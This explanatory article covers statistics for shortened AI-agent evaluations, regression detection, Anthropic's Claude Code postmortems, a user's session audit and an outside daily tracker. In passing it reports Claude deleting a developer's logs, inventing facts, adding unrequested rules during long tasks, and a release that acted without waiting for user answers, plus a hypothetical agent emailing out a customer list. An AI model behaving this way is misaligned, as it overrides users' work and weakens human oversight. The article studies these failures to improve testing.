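The table gives each method's average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points, and the share of pairs of runs it put in the right order. Each share is (τ + 1)/2, where τ is the Kendall rank correlation that She and Lin report. Ndzomga uses the same formula.

| Method | Error, 100 questions | Error, 200 | Error, 300 | Right order, 100 | Right order, 200 | Right order, 300 |
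|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused verdicts (approximate number run) | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 | 87% | 92% | 96% |
| Random sampling | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 | 88% | 91% | 94% |
| Fixed subset by difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 | 89% | 93% | 94% |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 91% | 95% | 97% |

Adaptive testing that models several abilities was the most accurate method at every test size. With 200 questions, or 38.5% of the benchmark, its estimate was off by 1.03 points on average. The version that models one ability is only worth using for fairly long tests. With 50 questions, its error was 6.46 points, compared with 4.41 for random sampling.

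Reusing verdicts gave by far the least accurate score estimates but ranked the runs about as well as the other methods. This is probably because the method rounds. It counts a question that passes 85% of the time as a certain pass, so if steady passes outnumber steady failures, the estimate is too high by about the same amount in every run, which hardly affects the ranking.

### Why Meta chose the fixed subset

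Meta deployed the fixed subset, although it was less accurate than the best adaptive test. In an adaptive test, each question depends on the answers before it, so the questions can't run in parallel as they do in Meta's evaluation system. With a fixed subset, the team also knows the workload in advance and can compare two runs question by question. Users can choose a subset of 100, 200, 300 or 400 questions.

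She and Lin then applied the same subsets, without recalibrating them, to 299 runs from five other agent families with different harnesses, tools and model configurations. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, close to the 1.40 on the original agent and lower than the 1.86 from random sampling. Ndzomga's results on eight public benchmarks would suggest a larger error, because small sets of tasks there still ranked agents well when the harness was new but predicted their scores much less accurately.

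Pooling the results obscures a weakness in one family of 51 runs, where the 200-question subset put only about 68% of pairs in the right order, compared with 73% for random sampling. Its average error there was an unremarkable 1.67 points, but the runs probably had similar scores, so small errors were enough to reorder them. Versions of an agent before and after a small change usually have similar scores too, so the method is likely to order them less accurately than the high percentages in the table suggest.

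Subsets calibrated on a single day's 14 runs did about as well as those calibrated on four weeks of runs, with an error of 1.41 points at 200 questions. She and Lin suggest that this may be because the agent was mature and changed little from day to day. They recommend recalibrating after any substantial change to the models, prompts, tools or execution system, or when the results of individual questions shift persistently. They also advise running the full benchmark from time to time to check the estimate.

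### What a one-point error means for a two-point drop

She and Lin measured errors in scores and rankings, but not how many regressions a shorter test would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. They list this as a limitation. Their figures still allow a rough calculation.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, an average error of 1.03 points means a standard deviation of about 1.3. If the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates for two versions has a standard deviation of 1.3 × √2, or about 1.8 points. Suppose a change lowers the score on the full benchmark by two points. The outcome depends on how large a drop the team treats as an alarm:

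| Alarm if the estimate falls by | False alarm when nothing changed | Two-point drop missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 50% | 14% |
| 1 point | 29% | 29% |
| 2 points | 14% | 50% |
| 3 points | 5% | 71% |

So a test that is accurate to about one point will miss most two-point drops if the team wants few false alarms. A fixed subset may do somewhat better than its average error implies, because part of that error comes from the choice of questions. The questions are the same in every run, so that part cancels out when one run's score is subtracted from another's.

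Full benchmark scores also vary between runs. She and Lin compare each estimate with the full result of the same run, so this variation adds to the estimation error. If full scores have a standard deviation of one point, as they did for one of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents, a comparison of two full runs will miss a real two-point drop 59% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate. A comparison of two 200-question adaptive runs will miss it 78% of the time, but would catch a five-point drop about 70% of the time, which may be good enough for a quick check. To detect smaller drops, a team can average over several nights. Comparing the average of seven nightly adaptive runs with that of the previous seven would catch about 74% of two-point drops, as long as the errors are independent.

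Stored transcripts can reduce the number of tasks further, but the predicted scores are too imprecise to detect small drops in a nightly regression test. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, had a language model summarise how earlier systems approached each coding task, then predicted a new system's score from the systems it most resembled. This reduced the average error from 13 points to 8 when the new system had run only one task. With 20 tasks the error was still more than 4 points, though the predictions are useful for placing a new system among known ones.

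### Tests that always pass

All the methods except random sampling use past results to choose which questions to run. This can be dangerous for safety tests, because the most important ones are often those the agent has always passed.

For example, a test might try to get an agent to email a customer list to an outside address. If the agent has refused every time for a week, a system that reuses verdicts records another pass without running the test. If the team has switched to a new model that sends the list, the report will still show a pass, hiding the new failure that the test was meant to catch. If the system counts only real runs as history, it will run the test again once the old results are more than seven days old, but the agent could leak data for most of a week before then.

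Adaptive testing has a similar weakness. A test that the agent passes 99% of the time has an information value of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one it passes half the time, so the method will hardly ever select it. Ndzomga recommends keeping only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. This cuts the number of tasks by 44–70%, and the remaining tasks rank agents well, but it would drop the email test. A subset stratified by difficulty includes some easy questions, but they are the same ones every night, and if the subset has 200 questions, the other 319 never run.

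Random sampling is better here if the team draws a new sample each night. Each test then has a 39% chance of running on any given night and a 91% chance of running at least once in five nights. The nightly score is less accurate, but the team will soon find a lasting failure.

Researchers have already used item response theory to shorten safety benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks and found that about ten adaptively chosen prompts could estimate scores on several of the benchmarks at 97–99% lower cost. They first removed every prompt on which all the models got the same result. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) did the same on six benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Such prompts don't help rank models, but a failure on one of them would be important in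 a regression test. Both studies used single prompts, not agents that act over many steps. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also caution that reproducing a benchmark's score with fewer prompts does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

Their short tests may be more useful for noticing that a provider has changed a model but kept its name. With 40 prompts per benchmark, at least one benchmark could distinguish the two models in 99.5% of the pairs they compared. A team could run such a check every night and start the full safety evaluation if the answers shift.

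For an agent that can do serious harm, it makes sense to run all the critical safety tests every time. The team can still save money by running only a selection of the quality questions, where an error of a point or two matters less.

### CASPER: finding the groups of tests that got worse

An accurate overall score doesn't show on which kinds of task a change has lowered performance. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) divide a test set into small groups, called slices, and try to predict the slices where a change has lowered performance.

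They used 500 coding tasks and an open-source agent called mini-swe-agent. From the old version's transcripts, CASPER extracts ten features of how the agent worked on each task, such as the share of its steps spent testing and whether it kept editing the same file. A search program then forms 52 to 60 slices of 5 to 19 tasks each. It looks for slices in which the agent worked in similar ways and either passed nearly all the tasks or failed nearly all of them, so that a few tasks can represent the rest.

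After a change, the team runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version. CASPER compares the results and the agent's behaviour with those of the old version and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have regressed. Developers can then run the remaining tasks in the highest-ranked slices. With 52 slices, the initial check takes 52 to 208 task runs instead of 500.

Muse and colleagues tried this on two changes of model and two changes of prompt:

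| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes raised the overall score, but each change lowered the scores of some slices. The second prompt change added almost 25 points to the overall score even though a fifth of the slices declined.

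CASPER ranked the slices better than a random order in every case, by 7.7% to 49.5%. The score is the area under a curve that shows what share of the regressed slices a developer has found after checking a given share of the list. With four tasks per slice, CASPER scored about 0.6, a random order scored 0.40 to 0.45, and a perfect order scored at most about 0.75.

A random order is an easy baseline to beat, because it ignores the results of the tasks that the team has just run. Ranking the slices by new failures among those tasks would be a fairer comparison, but Muse and colleagues don't report one. They also count any rise in a slice's failure rate as a regression, even a single extra failure. Liu and Han saw 13% of results change on a plain rerun of hard coding tasks. At that rate, a slice of six tasks has a 57% chance of at least one changed result, for better or worse, even if the agent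 hasn't changed. Some of the regressions that CASPER found may therefore be due to chance, and rerunning the old version would show how many.

Using CASPER on another kind of agent would require new features and retuning. A team can adopt the basic idea with less work by grouping its tests by what the agent is doing, such as making payments, sending email or deleting files, and reporting each group separately. A new failure in the payment tests is then visible even if the overall score has gone up.

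## Two series of faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

A company can test its agent thoroughly and still learn from users that the agent has become worse. This happened to Anthropic in the late summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, and the company published a postmortem each time. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the servers that run Anthropic's models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes to Claude Code that made the agent worse while the models stayed the same. All six faults affected quality rather than safety.

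| Fault | Start | End | Share of use | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | Fix on September 4, complete on all platforms by September 18 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% at the worst hour | Investigation after user reports |
| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | No figure; some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Same investigation |
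| Faulty token selection | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | No figure; confirmed only for Haiku 3.5 | Same investigation, then user reports about Opus 3 |
| Lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Most users, on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | User complaints |
| Lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | No figure; sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Investigation after user reports |
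| Length limit in the prompt | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | No figure; Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Tests during the investigation |

### Server faults in August and September 2025

The routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with a much longer context window. It affected few requests until August 29, when a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers.

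The percentages in the table understate how many people encountered this fault, because a coding agent sends many requests in a session. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a server that had answered one request was likely to get the follow-ups, so some users had persistently poor sessions while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18%.

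The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The token-selection fault was harder to diagnose. Before drawing each token, a server picks out the most probable candidates. Anthropic's models calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler that prepares the code for TPUs converted some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the server sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether. Anthropic had noticed one case in December 2024 and added a workaround.

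In August 2025 Anthropic fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method.

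Anthropic usually checked such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a first release to a small "canary" group, but none of these checks stopped the three faults.

### Changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. More reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer. The default for Opus 4.6 was high, and some users found that the screen seemed to freeze while the model was reasoning. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the decline acceptable. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box. Complaints began soon afterwards. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users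 stayed on the default.

The idle-session fault was a programming error. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it at every turn, so that the model can see why it made an edit. To save time and cost, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the code cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated clearing also made requests miss the cache that makes them cheaper, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

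This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, automated verification, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

The length limit was one instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no regression. It released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16, and users of the two older models received it too.

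### Why the tests passed

The evaluations missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a line of code, the agent runs the code, sees the error and corrects it. An evaluation that checks only whether the final code works then records a pass. The user still waits longer, and a user who asked a single question may get the broken line as the answer.

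Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Noise makes a fault like the routing error hard to detect when it affects a small share of requests. Suppose a test of single requests has a pass rate of 80%, and every misrouted request fails. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the pass rate falls by 0.64 points. By the formula for comparing two versions, detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 62,000 runs of each version. Even in the worst hour, if one in five of the misrouted requests that would have passed now failed, detection would take about 4,000 runs within that hour.

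The fault is much easier to find if the team records which kind of server answered each test request and compares pass rates between the kinds. At the same failure rate, about 120 runs on each kind would be enough to find it. Sticky routing makes this record more important, because a test program that is first routed to an unaffected server will probably keep being sent there, and its results will look normal.

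Anthropic's privacy controls restricted engineers' access to the affected conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The company saw complaints rise on August 29 but did not immediately connect the increase to that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

In 2026 the main gap was test coverage. Most tests start a new session and finish it without a long pause, so they never reach the code for resuming an idle one. Even a test that waited an hour could have missed the fault if it stopped after one turn, because the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning on that turn. To catch it, a test had to run at least two turns after the pause and check that the second request still contained the reasoning from the first. Developers can simulate the pause by moving the program's clock forward. The check needs no grader or repeated trials, since the reasoning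 is either in the request or missing.

Anthropic's staff did not find the fault through their own use either. Many used a build with new features under test instead of the public one, and an internal experiment with message queues made the problem harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public build. The workaround from December 2024 had hidden the token-selection bug in a similar way. A test may pass only because another part of the system masks an error, and the error can appear when that part changes.

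InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic missed the effect of the length limit because its suite of evaluations was too narrow to detect a small drop. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set while removing lines from the system prompt one at a time. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

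If that means three points, noise alone would not necessarily have hidden it. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, as they did for Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agent, comparing two runs of each version would detect a three-point drop about 85% of the time. A more likely explanation is that the original suite had too few tasks of the kind that the limit harmed. The drop could also have occurred by chance, since anyone who tries many evaluations will find a drop in some of them, and Anthropic does not report how many it tried. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because scores on the same evaluation fell for two models.

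### Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 saved sessions

Three weeks before the second postmortem, users had produced their own evidence from exported state. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a public complaint in Claude Code's repository on April 2. Laurenzo wrote that the agent had become unusable for complex engineering and attached a report covering 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Claude itself generated the report, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

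*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a post by the developer benvanik (2026), gives a full version with the same figures. The transcripts came from four software projects and covered January 30 to April 1. Claude had deleted logs from earlier in January that held much of the developer's work, so the audit could not use them in detail.

The most useful measure was the agent's number of file reads per file edit. An agent that reads the surrounding code first is less likely to break it.

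| Period | Reads per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The audit also estimated how much the model had been reasoning. From early March, transcripts increasingly left out the reasoning text but kept a signature for each block. In 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.97. From the signatures, the audit estimated that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of February.

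Other parts of the audit are weaker. A script that looked for phrases such as "good stopping point" and made the agent continue fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the developer wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so it may not have fired earlier only because it did not exist yet. The counts by type of phrase add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, which is a reason to recheck figures that a model compiled.

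The work had also changed. The developer ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. A person watching ten agents gives each less guidance, and new projects may need different amounts of reading. The first period also has few edits. Its 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the last period. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every week would have helped separate a change in the agent from a change in the work.

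InfoQ finds that the reported symptoms closely match the three causes in Anthropic's postmortem, but the dates fit less well. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before any of the three changes. The audit's data end six days after the idle-session fault began and two weeks before the length limit. The audit may have detected the lower default effort, but most of the decline in reading needs another explanation.

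In Anthropic's reply, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, said that leaving out the reasoning changed only what users saw, not how much the model reasoned. He accepted that two other changes, the lower default effort and adaptive thinking, would have affected the depth of reasoning. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each turn, arrived with Opus 4.6 on February 9. That date fits the audit well, but the new model itself could also account for some of the difference.

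A few hours later, after reading five transcripts from another user, Cherny reported that every request had used high effort. The turns in which the agent invented facts, such as a version number or a list of software packages, contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off until the model team had investigated. The user did so and reported similarly poor results. The postmortem two weeks later does not mention adaptive thinking, so its role in the decline remains unsettled.

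Even with these flaws, the audit shows that a team can get an early warning from transcripts it already has. Counting reads and edits requires no grader or extra model runs, and the count covers real work, including long and interrupted sessions. But a team can't identify the cause from the counts without a record of which model, harness version and settings were in use on each date.

### The remedies, and whether the earlier ones could have helped

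In 2025 Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the production servers that answer users, to catch problems such as the routing error. It added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

The first of the 2026 faults appeared less than six months later. Evaluations of the production servers could hardly have caught any of the three, because the servers were working. A test that sends its own prompts to the API sets its own effort level and system prompt, and it never runs Claude Code's procedure for resuming a session. The 2025 work may have helped in a more limited way, since Anthropic says it could immediately rule out the API and the servers as the cause.

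If the continuous evaluations had covered Claude Code itself, which an outside group tests daily, they might have shown the effect of the lower default effort. But Anthropic already knew about that effect and had underestimated how much users would mind. The evaluations would have missed the idle-session fault unless they included a pause, and the length limit unless they included tasks it affected.

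Anthropic's 2026 remedies are aimed at these gaps. More employees will use the exact public build. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt must go through a broad suite of evaluations on each model, and Anthropic will continue its line-by-line removal tests, called ablations. An ablation runs the agent with and without one line and attributes the difference in score to that line. This can mislead when lines interact, as they seem to have done here, since Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. If either of two lines is enough to cause the harm, removing only one changes nothing, so the test attributes no harm to either. Ablation also takes a lot of compute, since testing a 100-line prompt with 1,000 runs per line requires 100,000 runs for a single model.

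Changes that might make the agent less intelligent will also get a soak period, during which a new version stays in limited use before general release, and a gradual rollout to a growing share of users. A gradual rollout allows a fairer comparison than scores from different weeks, because both versions run on the same servers and handle the same kinds of request on the same days. But the comparison reveals a fault only if it uses a measure that the fault affects. Testing on a canary group missed the 2025 faults, and weeks of internal testing missed the effect of the length limit. Comparing reads per edit or user interruptions between the two groups of users might reveal a decline that benchmark scores do not.

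Soak periods are also hard to fit into a fast release schedule. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists ten versions of Claude Code between April 10 and April 18. Only a few changes can wait for a week of observation, and someone has to recognise which ones need it.

Anthropic is also improving its automated code review. When the company later ran the reviewer on the faulty changes, Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug if given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one known bug, and Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

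A team should also confirm that a reversal has taken effect. InfoQ reports that one user still found the brevity instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. A team could check for this without running the model by searching the released prompt for the deleted line.

The code for idle sessions has kept changing. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), the company began in October to summarise very long idle conversations in two of its apps. In November it withdrew a fix that had preserved earlier reasoning when users resumed certain older conversations. A test written after the March fault would need updating for both changes.

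### Which mechanisms could hide a safety regression

Dilution could hide a safety fault at least as well as a quality fault. If a few servers ran without a safety filter, the average violation rate would barely change, but sticky routing would leave some users unprotected for a whole session.

When an agent recovers from an error, the recovery can hide the fault from the grader. This is more dangerous in a safety test, because some actions can't be undone. An agent that corrupts a file path in a delete command may notice the error, restore the file from a backup and finish the task. A grader that checks only the final state records a success. The agent couldn't undo the mistake if there were no backup, or if it had emailed the wrong person.

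Faults that depend on the state of a session have already affected a safety control. In Claude Code's auto mode, software checks most actions instead of asking the user. Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251 records a fix for a fault in which sessions already running in auto mode did not return to the default when an organisation turned the mode off centrally. A test that applied the setting and then opened a new session would have passed. The idle-session fault could also have affected safety. The user's instructions stayed in the conversation, but an agent that had worked out only in its reasoning that a database was in live use could have lost that conclusion before the next command.

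Long sessions can also make an agent too cautious. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Edwin Arbus of Anthropic attributed some complaints to Claude's habit of inventing extra rules during a long task and keeping them after they stopped being useful. Anthropic had seen this with its models Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 and in its own work. A suite of short tasks is unlikely to reveal either problem.

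Testing the wrong configuration is an equally serious risk. If a team runs its safety evaluations at high effort but gives users medium effort by default, it has tested an agent that most users don't have. The same problem arises if the team tests a staff build whose permissions differ from those in the users' build.

The lower default effort is a different case, because the evaluations detected the loss and people accepted it. A team running safety tests can guard against this by setting limits on critical failures before it sees how much time or money a change would save.

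The 2026 remedies also fail to cover some changes that affect safety, because Anthropic reserved soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could reduce intelligence. In July, a new version of *Claude Code* began to proceed without an answer if the user did not respond to a question within 60 seconds (Alders, 2026). This reduced human control, but it might even have raised scores on a benchmark where nobody is present to answer. The release notes did not mention the change. A user reported it the next day, and Anthropic reversed it the day after that. Claude did most of the research for Alders's account, but the account includes the message from one of Alders's own sessions.

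Users noticed that change because a message appeared on their screens, and their complaints also prompted both investigations described in the postmortems. They are less likely to notice a safety failure such as a customer's details in a log file or a weakness in code that appears to work. During the 2026 episode, Fortune (2026) reported warnings from cybersecurity professionals that the declining code quality could be dangerous. To find safety failures like these, a team has to inspect logs, permissions and generated code, including in sessions that nobody has complained about.

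## A daily test of Claude Code by an outside group

Arguments about whether Claude Code has become worse mostly rest on users' impressions. MarginLab, a group outside Anthropic, gives the released program 50 coding tasks every day and publishes the share it solves. The test measures quality rather than safety, but a daily safety test would have the same statistical problems.

### How the tracker works

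MarginLab built its tracker in response to Anthropic's first postmortem, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark from Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. MarginLab chose its 50 tasks to reduce the risk that the solutions were in a model's training data.

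MarginLab runs the tasks directly in Claude Code, with no harness of its own, so the score covers the whole product, including the system prompt and the servers. In *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, qwesr123 quotes MarginLab as saying it has no affiliation with any frontier model provider and always uses the newest release of Claude Code with the best available model.

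MarginLab combines daily results into weekly and monthly totals and flags a change as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. To be flagged, a daily result (50 runs) must differ from the baseline by about 13.8 points, a weekly result (350 runs) by 4.8 and a monthly result (1,400 runs) by 2.3.

The tracker also records tokens, cost, running time and the number of tool calls. These can reveal a fault even when the agent corrects its own mistakes and the pass rate doesn't drop.

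### The alert of January 2026

In late January 2026, when the model was Opus 4.5, the tracker showed a significant decline. Claude Code had solved 54% of tasks in 655 runs over the previous month, compared with a baseline of 58%. In the discussion that followed on the technology forum Hacker News, mirrored on the site frontpage, Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied that a fault in the harness had appeared on January 26 and that the team had rolled it back on January 28. Thariq did not describe the fault.

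Another user asked whether Anthropic had its own tests for such declines. Thariq said it did, but that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for so many kinds of tasks. The team had since added evaluations for this fault.

A fault that lasted two days is unlikely to explain the whole decline. It could have affected at most three daily tests, on January 26, 27 and 28, or 150 of the 655 runs. To lower the average of all 655 by four points, it would have had to lower the pass rate in those 150 by

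4 × 655 / 150 = 17.5 points,

from 58% to about 40%. One commenter mentions a score of 50%, apparently from a recent day. Three days at 50% would have lowered the monthly average by only 1.8 points. Another user reported noticing worse behaviour before January 26, though that is one person's impression.

The rest of the decline may have had another cause, or it may have been chance.

### How certain was the baseline?

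If the true baseline is exactly 58%, the standard error of a pass rate from 655 runs is √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.93 points. A four-point drop is 2.07 standard errors. Chance would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, 3.8% of the time, so the drop is just statistically significant at the 5% level.

But MarginLab had to measure the baseline too. The user crazygringo objected on frontpage that the tracker seemed to allow for uncertainty in only one of the two numbers. Suppose the baseline also came from 655 runs. The standard error of the difference is then

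√(0.58 × 0.42/655 + 0.54 × 0.46/655) = 2.74 points,

and the same drop is only 1.46 standard errors. Chance would produce a change of that size about 14% of the time, so the alert would not have gone out. For a four-point drop to pass the 5% level, the baseline would need about 6,500 runs, or more than four months of daily tests.

The published thresholds suggest that MarginLab kept treating the baseline as exact after it moved to Opus 4.6. The formula gives the 13.8-point threshold for 50 runs if the baseline is about 55% and known exactly. The threshold for comparing two days of 50 runs each would be 19.5 points.

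The choice of baseline period also matters. One user asked why MarginLab's chosen level counted as a baseline, and another wondered whether the chart's first day, January 8, had been unusually good. If a group takes its baseline from a period when scores happened to be high, later scores will tend to be lower even if the agent stays the same.

### Running the same fifty tasks every day

The calculations above assume that the 655 runs are independent and have the same chance of success. Both assumptions are false, and the errors they cause work in opposite directions.

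Daily scores vary less when some tasks are much harder than others. If Claude Code passed 24 of the tasks 95% of the time, 15 of them 5% of the time and the other 11 half the time, its average would be 58% and its daily score would have a standard deviation of only 4.3 points, compared with 7.0 under the simple formula. If the real tasks were like this, the January drop would be statistically significant at the 5% level even against a baseline from only 655 runs.

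Shared conditions, such as overloaded servers, make the scores less steady. Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between runs on the same day. With m runs a day, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 runs and a correlation of just 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so 655 runs carry about as much information as 330 independent ones. The January drop would then fail the test even if the baseline were exact.

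MarginLab could account for both effects by measuring how much the daily scores vary during a period when nothing seems to have changed. Dividing the standard deviation of those scores by the square root of the number of days gives the standard error of the average, as long as one day's conditions don't carry over to the next.

Fifty tasks also cover a small part of what people do with a coding agent. A four-point drop is equivalent to going from always passing two tasks to always failing them. That could happen because the agent has become worse at one kind of problem, or because a software package that both tasks need is no longer available. The results for each task would show whether the drop came from a few tasks or many.

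### Looking at the results every day

A reader who checks a tracker every morning gives chance many opportunities. If nothing has changed, thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

Each day's monthly total shares most of its runs with the previous day's, so the totals are not independent. Separate false alarms are therefore rarer but last longer. A few unlucky days can keep the monthly figure below the threshold for weeks, and someone who sees the same warning every morning may mistake it for repeated confirmation.

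Requiring a larger daily drop reduces false alarms but misses small declines. A better remedy is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory quality control. It adds up small shortfalls from day to day, so a decline too small to notice on any one day eventually triggers an alarm.

Suppose the baseline is 58% and the team wants to detect a drop of about four points. Each day it subtracts that day's score from the baseline, subtracts a further 2 points (half the drop it wants to detect), and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the team sets it to zero.

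| Day | Score | Shortfall minus 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 60% | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 54% | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 46% | 10 | 18 |

The team raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, which it sets based on how often it will accept a false alarm. If daily scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, a limit of 43 gives one false alarm a year on average. The table below uses standard approximations to compare this method with rules applied to each day's score separately.

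| Rule | False alarm about every | Four-point drop found after | Ten-point drop found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day at least 14 points below baseline | 44 days | 13 days | 4 days |
| One day at least 19.5 points below baseline | 1 year | 75 days | 11 days |
| Running total of at least 43 | 1 year | 20 days | 6 days |

At the same rate of false alarms, the running total detects a four-point drop almost four times as fast as the daily rule. The 14-point rule is even faster, but only because it raises a false alarm every six weeks.

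An uncertain baseline is still a problem with CUSUM, and may be a worse one. If the team sets the baseline two points too high, the error cancels the allowance and the running total drifts up by chance. False alarms then come about every 53 days instead of once a year. A baseline from 655 runs has a standard error of almost two points, so an error that large is quite likely.

A team can track rare safety failures by counting violations over a week. An agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 runs will do so at least twice in a week of 350 runs about 5% of the time. If the rate rises to one in 100, the chance is 86%. Two violations in a week are therefore a reasonable trigger for a larger test, though somebody should read the transcript after the first.

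### More tasks, and what they cost

One critic on frontpage, ofirpress, a co-author of SWE-bench (the benchmark that inspired SWE-Bench Pro), attributed much of the movement in the scores to the small sample and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the results. Even five times a day, or 1,500 runs, would reduce the daily threshold from about 14 points to 2.5, if the runs were independent and the baseline exact.

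MarginLab's operators agreed that the daily results were too uncertain to be very useful and said that the weekly totals were more sensitive. They wanted larger samples but could not easily afford them. At API prices, 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day, so they used a $200-a-month subscription instead. At the same price per task, the co-author's proposal would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

MarginLab could cover more tasks without more runs. It could divide 350 tasks into seven sets of 50 and run one set each day, so that each task ran once a week. The weekly total would still be 350 runs, and two weeks could still be compared task by task. Scores from consecutive days would no longer be comparable, but 50 tasks are too few for a daily score to be very informative anyway.

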